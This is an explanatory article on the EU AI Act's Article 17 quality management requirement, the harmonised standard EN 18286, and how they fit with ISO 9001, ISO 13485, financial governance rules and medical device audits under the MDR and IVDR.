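# How the EU's AI quality management standard fits with ISO 9001, ISO 13485 and financial governance rules

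## What quality system does the AI Act require, and which existing ones may count towards it?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Large parts of it are product safety law. Providers of certain AI systems have to show that the systems meet legal requirements before they go on sale. A "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Article 17 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to run a quality management system.

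A quality management system (QMS) consists of the documented policies, procedures and responsibilities by which an organisation makes sure its products meet requirements. It covers how the organisation works more than any single product, including who may approve a design, which tests come before a release, how staff handle complaints and how long the company keeps its records. Manufacturers used such systems long before anyone regulated AI. The best-known template is ISO 9001, from the International Organization for Standardization, and makers of medical devices commonly follow ISO 13485, a related standard for their sector. Banks and insurers rarely use the term QMS, but EU financial law regulates their internal governance. Many providers of high-risk AI therefore already have a quality system or governance arrangements in place, and the Act treats these very differently.

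### Which AI systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, describes the first case as the product safety route. This route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if an EU law listed in Annex I of the Act applies and requires an outside check before sale. Showing before sale that a product meets the legal requirements is called conformity assessment. Some manufacturers may do this themselves, while others must go through a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state.

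Annex I lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include medical devices. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under the laws in Section B, such as those on civil aviation, and Article 17 is not one of them.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, narrowed the product route. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a feature that only shortens the wait for a lift would not normally count as a safety component.

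The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples. The list also includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, which is how banks and insurers become providers of high-risk AI.

### The thirteen elements

Article 17(1), in the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 17*, requires a system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation", set down in written policies, procedures and instructions. It must cover at least these points:

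- (a) a strategy for regulatory compliance, including how the provider will get through conformity assessment and how it will manage later changes to the AI system
- (b) methods for designing the system and for controlling and verifying the design
- (c) methods for development, quality control and quality assurance
- (d) examination, testing and validation before, during and after development, and how often each takes place
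- (e) the technical specifications and standards the provider applies and, where harmonised standards leave gaps or the provider applies them only in part, its other means of complying
- (f) data management, from collection and labelling through filtering and storage to retention
- (g) the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act requires
- (h) post-market monitoring under Article 72, which means gathering evidence on how the system performs once it is in use
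- (i) procedures for reporting serious incidents under Article 73
- (j) communication with authorities, notified bodies, other companies in the chain, customers and other interested parties
- (k) record-keeping for all relevant documents and information
- (l) management of resources, including security of supply
- (m) an accountability framework that fixes the responsibilities of management and staff for every point above

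Some of these requirements would be ordinary in any quality manual. Points (g), (h) and (i) are only one line each, but each brings in another article of the Act with its own detailed duties.

Article 17(2) requires providers to implement the thirteen elements in proportion to the size of their organisation. The Omnibus added that this applies in particular to small and medium-sized enterprises, start-ups and "small mid-caps", which are companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms.

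Even with this concession, providers of any size must keep to the degree of rigour and level of protection needed for their AI systems to comply. A start-up of five people might cover point (m) with a single page stating who is responsible for what, but it cannot leave the point out.

### Existing systems: "may include" and "deemed"

Article 17(3) covers providers that already have QMS duties under EU law for their sector. The standard example is medical device makers, which must run a QMS under the regulations on medical devices (2017/745, the MDR) and in vitro diagnostic devices (2017/746, the IVDR). Such providers "may include" the thirteen elements in their existing system, so they can keep one set of documents and one line of responsibility. They must still cover all thirteen, so a device maker whose existing procedures cover eleven has to add procedures for the other two.

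Article 17(4) deems financial institutions to have met the QMS duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law, except for three elements that they must still put in place. The other ten elements, such as design verification, are deemed met whether or not the governance rules cover them. Device makers are not deemed compliant in this way. The Omnibus replaced only paragraph 2 of Article 17, so the 2026 amendments left this difference in place.

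A new Article 2(13) allows certain duties, including those in Article 17, to be limited for some products. The product must fall under a Section A law that gives equivalent or higher protection, and the overall level of protection must not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts specifying which systems and duties are affected. Until such an act covers a product, its maker should plan for all thirteen elements.

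ISO 9001 fits neither paragraph. Article 17(3) depends on a legal duty to have a QMS under sectoral EU law, and ISO 9001 is a voluntary standard. An ISO 9001 certificate therefore has no legal effect under the AI Act. Strictly, the same is true of an ISO 13485 certificate. A device maker comes within Article 17(3) because the MDR or IVDR requires it to have a QMS, and following ISO 13485 is a common way to meet that requirement.

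Article 17 does not require a second, separate system, so a company certified to ISO 9001 can extend the sound procedures it already has, such as those for document control or staff competence, to its AI products. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith's newsletter article on the draft European standard for the AI Act's QMS, lists ISO 9001 among the existing frameworks the standard has to work alongside. This concerns practical compatibility and does not give an ISO 9001 certificate legal standing.

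The draft standard also differs from ISO 9001 in purpose, as the sample in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) makes explicit. In ISO 9001, quality includes customers' expectations, while in the draft it means compliance with the AI Act, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruitment tool may satisfy every employer that buys it while unlawfully marking down older applicants, who are not its customers.

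### How the European standard came about

The standard is EN 18286:2026, "Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". It is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it sends a request to one or more of the recognised European standards organisations and reviews what they produce. If the review is positive, it adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

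That last step gives a standard its legal force. A provider who follows a cited standard is presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the burden is then on public authorities to disprove conformity. Using the standard is voluntary, and point (e) of Article 17(1) allows for providers who comply by other means, but they have to show that they meet the requirements.

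The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. Its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, covered ten areas, including quality management. The two bodies have had a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, since 2021.

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, did not become the Act's harmonised QMS standard, although many had expected it to. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, published it in December 2023, and the following month the law firm DLA Piper (2024) wrote that CEN and CENELEC were expected to adopt it. According to Smith, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, signalled in May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the Act as adopted. Danish Standards, which runs the secretariat of JTC 21, told companies that ISO/IEC 42001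 would give no presumption of conformity and that a "homegrown" European standard would.

The Commission's stated reason is that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the QMS in the Act. The underlying principle is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the 2023 request and allows CEN and CENELEC to build on ISO or IEC standards only where these are consistent with the Act's definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations.

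ISO management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be uncertainty about the organisation's own objectives, but the Commission's request requires the Act's definition, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Smith also points out that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select from a list of controls, whereas a harmonised standard cannot leave compliance to the provider's discretion in that way. These seem good reasons for a new text, though it disadvantages companies that had already invested in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft tried to reduce that disadvantage with one annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and another matching them to those of ISO 9001.

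CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the revised one of 31 August 2025. JTC 21 had approved the QMS project only in October 2024. National standards bodies could vote and comment on the draft, prEN 18286, during a public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, could also comment. The draft passed its formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates adoption to 12 July. CEN-CENELEC announced the publication, describing it as the first standard in support of the Act.

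The standard was cited in October 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 made it applicable as a harmonised standard from 14 October, and *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The Parliament's briefing also lists it as a harmonised standard published that month. Citation decisions can include restrictions that withhold the presumption of conformity from particular clauses, so a provider relying on EN 18286 should read the decision together with the standard's Annex ZA, which sets out the legal requirements each clause is meant to cover.

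It is not fully settled whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. In its 2025 request, the Commission described the presumption as attaching to Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI system itself. Article 17 is in a different section of the Act, among the duties of providers, and Smith wrote before publication that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for it. Under the Omnibus's addition to Article 40(2), the Commission is to request further standards that support joint compliance with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws, and the text refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections. The Commission's decision to cite a standard devoted to Article 17 suggests that it sees no obstacle, but the courts ultimately decide what the presumption covers.

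EN 18286 covers only the management system, so a provider can follow it fully and still have to show by other means that its AI system meets Articles 9 to 15. As of October 2026, the companion standards on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight were still in development. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

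### When the duty starts

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. They write in the Omnibus recitals that this delay, together with slow preparations in the member states, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules, including Article 17, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Providers of Annex III systems have a little over thirteen months between the citation of EN 18286 and the date they need a working QMS, and makers of Annex I products have eight months more.

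## How does the AI quality standard fit with ISO 9001 and ISO 13485?

Companies with a certified quality system will want to meet Article 17 by adding to it. How much of the existing system they can keep depends partly on each standard's definition of "quality", which determines what the procedures are meant to achieve.

ISO 9000, which sets out the vocabulary used in ISO 9001, defines quality as the degree to which a product's characteristics fulfil requirements. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), of the British Standards Institution (BSI), explain in their webinar *EN 18286* that these are the requirements of customers and other interested parties. They include needs that are generally implied, even if nobody has written them down.

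The AI standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), adopts this definition but removes the reference to degree and inserts "regulatory" before "requirements". It also drops implied needs from the definition of a requirement. An AI system therefore either meets the legal requirements or fails them. The standard narrows "complaint" too, to a claim that the system breaks regulatory requirements or causes harm.

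ISO 13485 is closer to the AI standard than ISO 9001 is. Its subtitle is "Requirements for regulatory purposes", and it concentrates on safe devices that meet customer and legal requirements, with less emphasis than ISO 9001 on customer satisfaction. Device makers are therefore used to measuring quality against legal requirements, but they will be less familiar with protecting fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

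### What EN 18286 contains

Naderi and colleagues divide the standard into two layers. Clauses 4 to 7 and clause 10 cover the organisation, including its leadership, planning, staff and reviews. Clauses 8 and 9 cover each AI system from first idea to retirement. Naderi and colleagues consider ISO/IEC 42001 most similar to the first layer, and ISO 13485 and EU product law most similar to the second. The comparison is sound, although BSI sells certification and training for such standards. The draft shares clause titles with ISO 13485, such as "Management responsibility" and "Product realization".

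All clause numbers here are from the October 2025 draft, and some have probably changed. In the draft's contents list, reproduced by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026), clause 7 ends at 7.3, clause 8 at 8.7 and clause 9 at 9.6. The BSI webinar of July 2026 refers in places to clauses 7.4, 8.8 and 9.7, which suggests that the drafters renumbered parts of the later text. They appear to have kept the topics, since BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry for the published edition, lists nearly the same ones in the same order. Clause titles are therefore a more reliable way than numbers to find a clause in that edition.

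Clause 4 requires the provider to define which AI systems the QMS covers and to write a strategy for regulatory compliance. For each legal requirement on the AI system itself, the provider must choose how to show compliance. It can use a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal or "common specifications", which the Commission adopts. It can also use another standard or its own technical solution, but then it must justify the choice and document evidence that the system meets the requirement.

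Under clause 8, the provider translates the law into requirements for specific features that engineers can build and test. The requirements must be complete, unambiguous and consistent with each other, and the test plans must give numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for passing. "The system shall be accurate" would fail because it is ambiguous and gives no verifiable criterion.

Clause 9 covers suppliers, changes and what happens once the system is in use. It lets providers plan some changes in advance, which suits systems that keep learning. The provider can describe the expected changes, how it will test them and what new risks they bring, so that the original conformity assessment takes them into account.

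Some of the draft is only advice. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft's clause on environmental sustainability uses "should" throughout, and providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. A provider could therefore follow the draft without consulting anyone affected by its system, but it must still manage the risks to their rights.

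Companies whose AI is not high-risk can also use the standard, but they gain less. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could assess about 47% of the standard as written for such companies, and another 37% after reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, including the compliance strategy, has no content for them because the legal duties behind it do not apply.

### How it matches ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001

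The draft's matching annexes, C for ISO 9001:2015 and D for ISO/IEC 42001:2023, pair the clauses as follows.

| Clause in the draft | ISO 9001:2015 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 4.3 General, regulatory requirements, scope | 4.2 to 4.4 | 4.2 to 4.4 |
| 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance | None | None |
| 4.5 Documented information | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 Management responsibility | 5 | 5 |
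| 6 Planning | 6 | 6 |
| 7 Support | 7.1, 7.2 and 8.2.1 | 7 |
| 8 Product realization | 8 | 8 |
| 9 Operation and control | None | None |
| 10 Performance evaluation | 9 and 10 | 9 and 10 |

The table is a rough guide and can overstate or understate the overlap between standards. Where a cell is empty, a company may already have relevant processes in place. For example, clause 9 of the draft includes supplier control and corrective action, and ISO 9001 has requirements for both. Annex D shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for any of clause 9, even though a note in the draft describes the text on documenting corrective action as identical to clause 10.2 of that standard.

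The draft can also require more than ISO 9001 where Annex C lists a matching clause. Annex C matches the draft's clause on communication to ISO 9001's clause on communicating with customers, but the draft also requires procedures for dealing with national authorities, including answering their formal requests for documents in good time. Similarly, the draft's clause 8 includes detailed data management, for which Naderi and colleagues find no equivalent in ISO 9001. They also find none for the Act's post-market monitoring or serious incident reporting.

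For a company that uses ISO 9001, the management procedures carry over well, and most of the work is in the controls on each AI system. A company that uses ISO/IEC 42001 is somewhat closer to meeting the EU standard, because the EU standard includes several passages adapted from it. Smith explains that the notes identifying these passages are meant to help existing ISO/IEC 42001 users. But some controls that are optional in ISO/IEC 42001, such as those on data, are compulsory under the AI Act.

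Annex C may also soon be out of date, because it refers to the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 and ISO planned to publish a new edition in autumn 2026. The new edition keeps the structure that ISO uses for all its management standards, so the broad matches should hold, but companies moving to it should check the individual clauses.

### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA, the table that links clauses to articles of the AI Act, has more legal weight than Annexes C and D because it defines where the presumption of conformity can apply. In the draft, each of the thirteen elements in Article 17(1) has at least one matching clause. For example, data management corresponds to clause 8.5 and incident reporting to clause 9.5. The table also lists Article 72, on post-market monitoring, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation.

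Clause 8.1 covers risk management, one of the thirteen elements, only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. EN 18286 does not explain how to build one, so the provider needs another standard or its own method.

The table lists Article 17(2), the proportionality rule, as "Not covered". The draft's introduction allows for the provider's size, but a small company that simplifies its procedures has to justify that choice under the Act itself, without relying on the presumption of conformity. Articles 17(3) and 17(4), on existing sectoral systems and financial institutions, do not appear, which is unsurprising because they contain no technical requirements for a standard to specify.

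The table omits several of the draft's clauses, including those on quality policy, staff competence, corrective action and performance reviews. These are standard parts of ISO 9001, so much of what a certified company finds familiar in the draft corresponds to no specific point in Article 17. Skipping these clauses would still be risky, because clause 4.1, which is in the table, requires a QMS that follows the requirements of the whole document.

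### One system for medical devices

The draft does not require a separate QMS. Its introduction notes that medical device makers, for example, commonly follow ISO 13485, and calls it "desirable" to incorporate the new requirements into existing processes. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, likewise says the requirements were drafted to integrate with existing management systems.

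In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group (which brings together the member states' device authorities) and the AI Board (its counterpart for the AI Act) published joint guidance that takes the same approach. MDCG 2025-6 / AIB 2025-1 confirms that manufacturers can include the AI Act's QMS elements in the system they already run under the MDR or IVDR, as Article 17(3) allows. The guidance is not binding and predates both the published standard and the Omnibus, but neither changed this.

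The draft has no annex mapping it to ISO 13485, and BSI's summary of the published edition mentions mappings only to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as not specific to any sector, which may be why. Device makers have to map EN 18286 to ISO 13485 themselves.

For example, a company certified to ISO 13485 might make software that flags suspected pneumonia and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. The software is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment under the MDR, so it is also a high-risk AI system. The table compares the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 with the draft.

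| Part of the QMS | ISO 13485 | Draft EN 18286 | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document control | 4.2.4, 4.2.5 | 4.5 | Reuses its procedure for the new AI documents |
| Design control | 7.3 | 8.3, 8.4 | Reuses its design stages and adds the AI Act's requirements to the design inputs |
| Suppliers | 7.4 | 9.2 | Reuses its supplier checks for image sources and labelling firms |
| Corrective action | 8.5.2 | 9.6 | Reuses its procedure and checks its other AI products for the same fault |
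| Risk management | 7.1, with ISO 14971 | 8.1 | Extends it to fundamental rights |
| Post-market monitoring | 8.2.1 | 9.4 | Extends it to AI performance and effects on rights |
| Incident reporting | 8.2.3 | 9.5 | Extends it to breaches of fundamental rights obligations |
| Data management | No dedicated clause | 8.5 | Adds procedures from data collection to disposal |
| Compliance strategy | No dedicated clause | 4.4 | Adds the AI Act to its regulatory planning |

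Even where the company can reuse a procedure, some of the content has to change. For example, its design inputs probably specify how many cases of pneumonia the software must detect. They now also have to cover matters such as human oversight, including how a radiologist can see and overrule a wrong result. The procedure for approving and testing those inputs can stay the same.

Device makers need to do more post-market monitoring under the draft. They already collect complaints and other feedback from users, but an AI system can get worse without anyone complaining. For example, if a hospital installs a new scanner whose images differ slightly from the training data, the software might miss more cases. The draft requires the company to monitor performance actively and to define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, which can include a gradual decline in performance. If the company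 cannot detect problems without the hospital's help, its instructions for use must include any monitoring requirements for the hospital that are needed to reduce risk.

Clause 9.5 requires serious incidents to be reported within two days if critical infrastructure is involved, ten days for a death and 15 days for everything else. The X-ray company should not simply copy this draft clause, because it omits an exception in the AI Act. Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports on medical devices to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, because the MDR has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries. A company that followed the clause literally could report the same death under both laws.

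Data management is the largest addition. Clause 8.5 covers how the company acquires, labels, filters, stores and retains its X-ray images, and what happens to data it no longer needs when it retires the software. ISO 13485 controls records and purchased goods, but it has no clause on assembling a training set. EVS's *IEC PAS 63621:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body, describes a new specification that adds data management requirements to the quality systems of companies making medical devices with AI. Their data suppliers can use it too. The specification could help, but it is not the Act's harmonised standard, so the company would still have to compare it with clause 8.5.

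The compliance strategy is less new than the table suggests. ISO 13485 has no separate clause for one, but Article 10(9) of the MDR requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, in wording close to the AI Act's. The company can extend that strategy to show how it will meet each of the AI Act's requirements and which standards it will use.

### Risk management beyond patient safety

Device makers usually manage risk under ISO 14971. They identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, reduce the risks and check the risk that remains. The planned AI standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, takes a similar approach. The main difference is what counts as harm. ISO 14971 covers injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment. The definition in the draft of EN 18286, taken from prEN 18228, also includes interference with fundamental rights.

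Suppose the X-ray software detects pneumonia well on average but misses it more often in women. Under ISO 14971, each missed case is a possible injury, and the company might judge the overall risk acceptable. Under the wider definition, the company must also consider whether the difference amounts to discrimination, which good average performance does not rule out.

The usual scoring methods may not work for such harms. Many device makers grade severity on a scale from minor injury to death, which has no obvious place for discrimination or a loss of privacy. The draft definition of severity does not require a numerical score. For rights, it focuses on how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone and whether those affected include children or other groups at particular risk. To check that its safeguards work, the company can consult affected groups, independent experts or the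 public bodies that enforce these rights.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228:2026* (2026) is marked as a draft that may change without notice. A company can start covering rights in its existing risk files, but it should expect to revise them.

Newer guidance helps with the technical side. EVS's catalogue entry for *CEN ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026) describes it as guidance on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning, excluding those that use large language models or generative AI. The pneumonia detector could be covered, but a version that used a language model to write the radiologist's report would not.

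### Why ISO 13485 gives no presumption under the AI Act

Smith notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that harmonised standards support specific legislation. Each one therefore gives a presumption of conformity only with the law under which the Official Journal cites it. EN ISO 13485, the European edition of ISO 13485, has been on the MDR list since January 2022. The Commission keeps that list in Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182, which it amended in October 2024 (European Commission, 2024). Neither this listing under the MDR nor the citation of EN 18286 under the AI Act has any effect under the other law.

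The X-ray company can still run a single QMS, with one document control procedure that satisfies both standards. But it has to check that procedure against each standard to claim both presumptions of conformity, and it may have to check again if either standard changes.

The European Parliament and Council want to reduce this duplication through joint standards, which the Commission is to request under the amended Article 40(2). For medical devices, the standards bodies might add AI requirements to EN ISO 13485 or write a device-specific companion to EN 18286. If the Commission cited either text under both laws, manufacturers could follow that one text for both.

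Such a standard is unlikely to be ready by the first deadline. EN 18286 took two years from project approval to citation. At the same pace, a joint standard begun in December 2026 would be ready in December 2028, four months after the rules start to apply to AI in medical devices. Manufacturers should therefore plan to use both EN ISO 13485 and EN 18286.

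## Will medical device makers be audited twice?

Device makers do not face a separate audit under the AI Act, because the notified body that audits them under the MDR or IVDR must check the Act's requirements in the same procedure. That audit will cover more, though, and the notified body must qualify to assess AI. It is uncertain how many notified bodies will have qualified by August 2028, when the rules start to apply to devices. A pending reform of the MDR and IVDR would remove medical devices from this part of the Act, possibly before that date.

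### The audits device makers already have

The MDR sorts devices into classes by risk. Manufacturers can assess most devices in the lowest class, class I, themselves, but they need a notified body for class IIa and above. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher.

Under the usual procedure, in Annex IX of the MDR, the notified body starts by auditing the QMS. Its auditors read the company's procedures and visit its premises and, where appropriate, those of its suppliers. They also examine the technical documentation for each of the riskiest devices, such as those in class III, and for a representative sample of most others. If the company passes, the notified body issues certificates that last up to five years.

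The notified body then returns at least once every 12 months for a surveillance audit. It must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The IVDR follows the same pattern. Many manufacturers already have the same body certify them to ISO 13485 and combine the two audits in one visit.

### How the AI assessment joins the device audit

Article 43(3) of the AI Act requires providers of AI under Section A laws to follow the conformity assessment procedure of those laws, which for device makers is the MDR or IVDR procedure. The original 2024 text made the requirements for the AI system itself part of that assessment, but it did not mention the QMS required by Article 17. Article 43(3) therefore did not require notified bodies to check whether a device maker's QMS met the AI Act.

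The Omnibus closed this gap. In the new text, published by the Future of Life Institute, assessment of the Article 17 QMS "shall also be undertaken". The paragraph now refers to more of Annex VII, which describes how a notified body assesses a provider under the AI Act.

| What the notified body covers | Original Article 43(3) | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system (Articles 8 to 15) | Yes | Yes |
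| Access to data and models, and further tests (Annex VII, points 4.3 to 4.5) | Yes | Yes |
| The QMS under Article 17 | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Approval of the QMS and of later changes (Annex VII, point 3) | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Surveillance of the QMS (Annex VII, point 5) | Not mentioned | Yes |

In recital 18 the legislators call this a "technical correction" that brings Article 43(3) into line with the list of providers' duties in Article 16. That is fair for the manufacturer's duties, since Article 17 already applied, but the change expands the audit. The notified body now has to approve the AI parts of the QMS, examine planned changes to them and keep checking that the company follows them.

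All of this can still fit into one audit. Point 5 of Annex VII requires periodic audits but sets no frequency, so the yearly MDR visit can cover both laws. Recital 18 confirms that the combined QMS allowed by Article 17(3) is acceptable here. The auditors would then check shared procedures, such as document control, only once and spend the extra time on matters such as data management.

Some of that extra work will be unfamiliar to device makers. The notified body can demand full access to training, validation and test data where its task requires it. If the notified body is not satisfied with the company's tests, it has to run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the system fails the assessment because of its training data, the company has to retrain it before applying again.

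The rules are also written for a single auditor. The MDR does not let a manufacturer apply to two notified bodies for the same assessment, and Article 43(3) of the AI Act has no procedure for splitting off the AI part. A company whose notified body is not qualified to assess AI would therefore probably have to move to one that is. That could be more disruptive than a second audit, because the new body would have to learn the company's devices and files.

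Article 43(3) lets notified bodies under the MDR assess AI systems against Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17, which covers the QMS, is in Section 3. The same paragraph requires an assessment of the QMS, so the legislators must have meant the same body to carry it out, but they did not state this.

Article 43(3) leaves out the part of Annex VII under which a notified body issues a separate AI certificate for the technical documentation. The Act also provides for a single technical file and a single declaration of conformity where two product laws apply. It does not specify how the notified body should record its approval of the Article 17 QMS, but extending the existing MDR certificate would be simplest.

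Under the amended text, the maker of a device that also appears in Annex III, as some software for emergency patient triage does, still follows only the device procedure.

### Will there be enough notified bodies?

A notified body designated under the MDR can assess AI only if the authority that notified it has checked the body's independence and its AI competence. Under the amended Article 43(3), the body must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

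A new Annex XIV divides those designations by product law and by technology. To assess the chest X-ray software discussed earlier, a notified body would need the code for AI under the MDR and probably the one for machine learning on images and video. Generative AI has its own code, so a notified body with experience in image analysis may be unable to take on a device that drafts clinical reports.

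Notified bodies were short of capacity even before the AI Act. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023, 2025), which would reform the MDR and IVDR, the European Commission recalls that notified bodies' limited capacity and manufacturers' poor preparation had threatened the supply of critical devices. Legislators responded by giving older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, to obtain MDR certificates. Notified bodies will therefore still be assessing the last of those devices when AI assessments become compulsory in August 2028.

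Existing AI devices will not all need auditing at once. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception, and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030. This could affect companies that sell to public hospitals. Article 111(2) also gives manufacturers a reason to launch new devices before August 2028, which would bring forward some of the demand for MDR audits.

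The Omnibus is meant to make designation easier. Under the new Article 28(8), a notified body can submit a single application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and its sectoral law. A body designated under several Section A laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. But the single procedure is available only where the sectoral law provides for it. The MDR and IVDR date from 2017 and have no such procedure for AI, and the Omnibus did not amend them. Until they are amended, notified bodies for devices must apply separately, though they can reuse documents from their existing designations to speed up the application.

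The deadline is unclear. According to recital 18, existing notified bodies should have the power to assess AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which takes them to 27 January 2028. Article 43(3) requires them to apply for designation by 28 January 2028, but does not say that their power to assess ends then.

The difference matters because the duties for devices start six months later. If the power lapses in January 2028, a notified body still waiting for its designation in August could not assess any AI device. If the power continues, the notified body can assess devices while the authorities consider its application. The second reading seems better, since a recital cannot override the article it explains, and a power that expired before the duties began would be of little use. A cautious notified body should still apply well before the deadline, because designations under the MDR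 have often taken more than a year.

### Duplicate duties and their cost

Even with a single audit, a manufacturer may have to prove similar things under two laws. This is the main complaint of MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Under the MDR, its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety throughout the product's life. The association argues that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat that process without adding a meaningful safety check.

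This goes too far as a description of the law, because Article 43(3) does not create a separate pathway. The argument is stronger for monitoring after sale, where the two laws overlap heavily, than for training data, because ISO 13485 has no dedicated clause on training data and poor data can harm patients. The manufacturers that MedTech Europe represents would pay for the longer audits, so they have an incentive to overestimate the overlap. But they know best how much of their documentation they would have to write twice.

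The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 that could reduce the duplication. They will cover how to apply Article 17(3) and the related rules on combining documentation and risk management. Under Article 96(1)(g), they are meant to avoid duplication and keep additional burdens low. They could settle practical questions, such as whether one corrective action procedure is enough for both laws, but they will not remove any duty.

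The delegated acts under Article 2(13), due a day later, can do that where device law already protects people at least as well. Supplier control and record-keeping look like good candidates, but managing risks to fundamental rights does not, because device law focuses on health and safety.

Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day would enter into force between November 2027 and February 2028, unless both told the Commission earlier that they had no objection. Companies would then have six to nine months before their duties begin. Most will need to design their procedures before they know which parts they can leave out.

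The amended Article 63 also lets small and medium-sized enterprises meet certain elements of the Article 17 QMS in a simplified way, provided that they have no partner or linked enterprises. The original rule covered only microenterprises. The Commission still has to specify the elements in guidelines, and the article sets no date for them. The concession does not reduce a manufacturer's obligations under the MDR.

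### Taking devices out of Section A

A more radical remedy is to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Article 17 and the AI Act's other duties for providers of high-risk systems would then no longer apply directly to device makers. Notified bodies would still audit devices under the MDR and IVDR, but would not need an AI Act designation to do so. The number of audits would stay the same, but how much the auditors have to check about AI would change, depending on the rules that replaced the Act's.

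The Omnibus did this for machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation to Section B and ordering the Commission to add AI requirements to that regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The delegated acts have to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and several duties of providers, including the QMS under Article 17, so machinery makers will find much of the AI Act in the Machinery Regulation. Until machinery has its own AI standards, those cited under the AI Act can give a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements.

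Medical devices were nearly moved to Section B too. On 26 March 2026 Parliament adopted its amendments to the Omnibus, recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) explains that one of them would have moved the laws in Section A to Section B. The Council wanted to keep parallel requirements under the AI Act and device law, according to MedTech Europe, which had lobbied for a single set of rules in the MDR and IVDR. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that the final compromise left devices in Section A.

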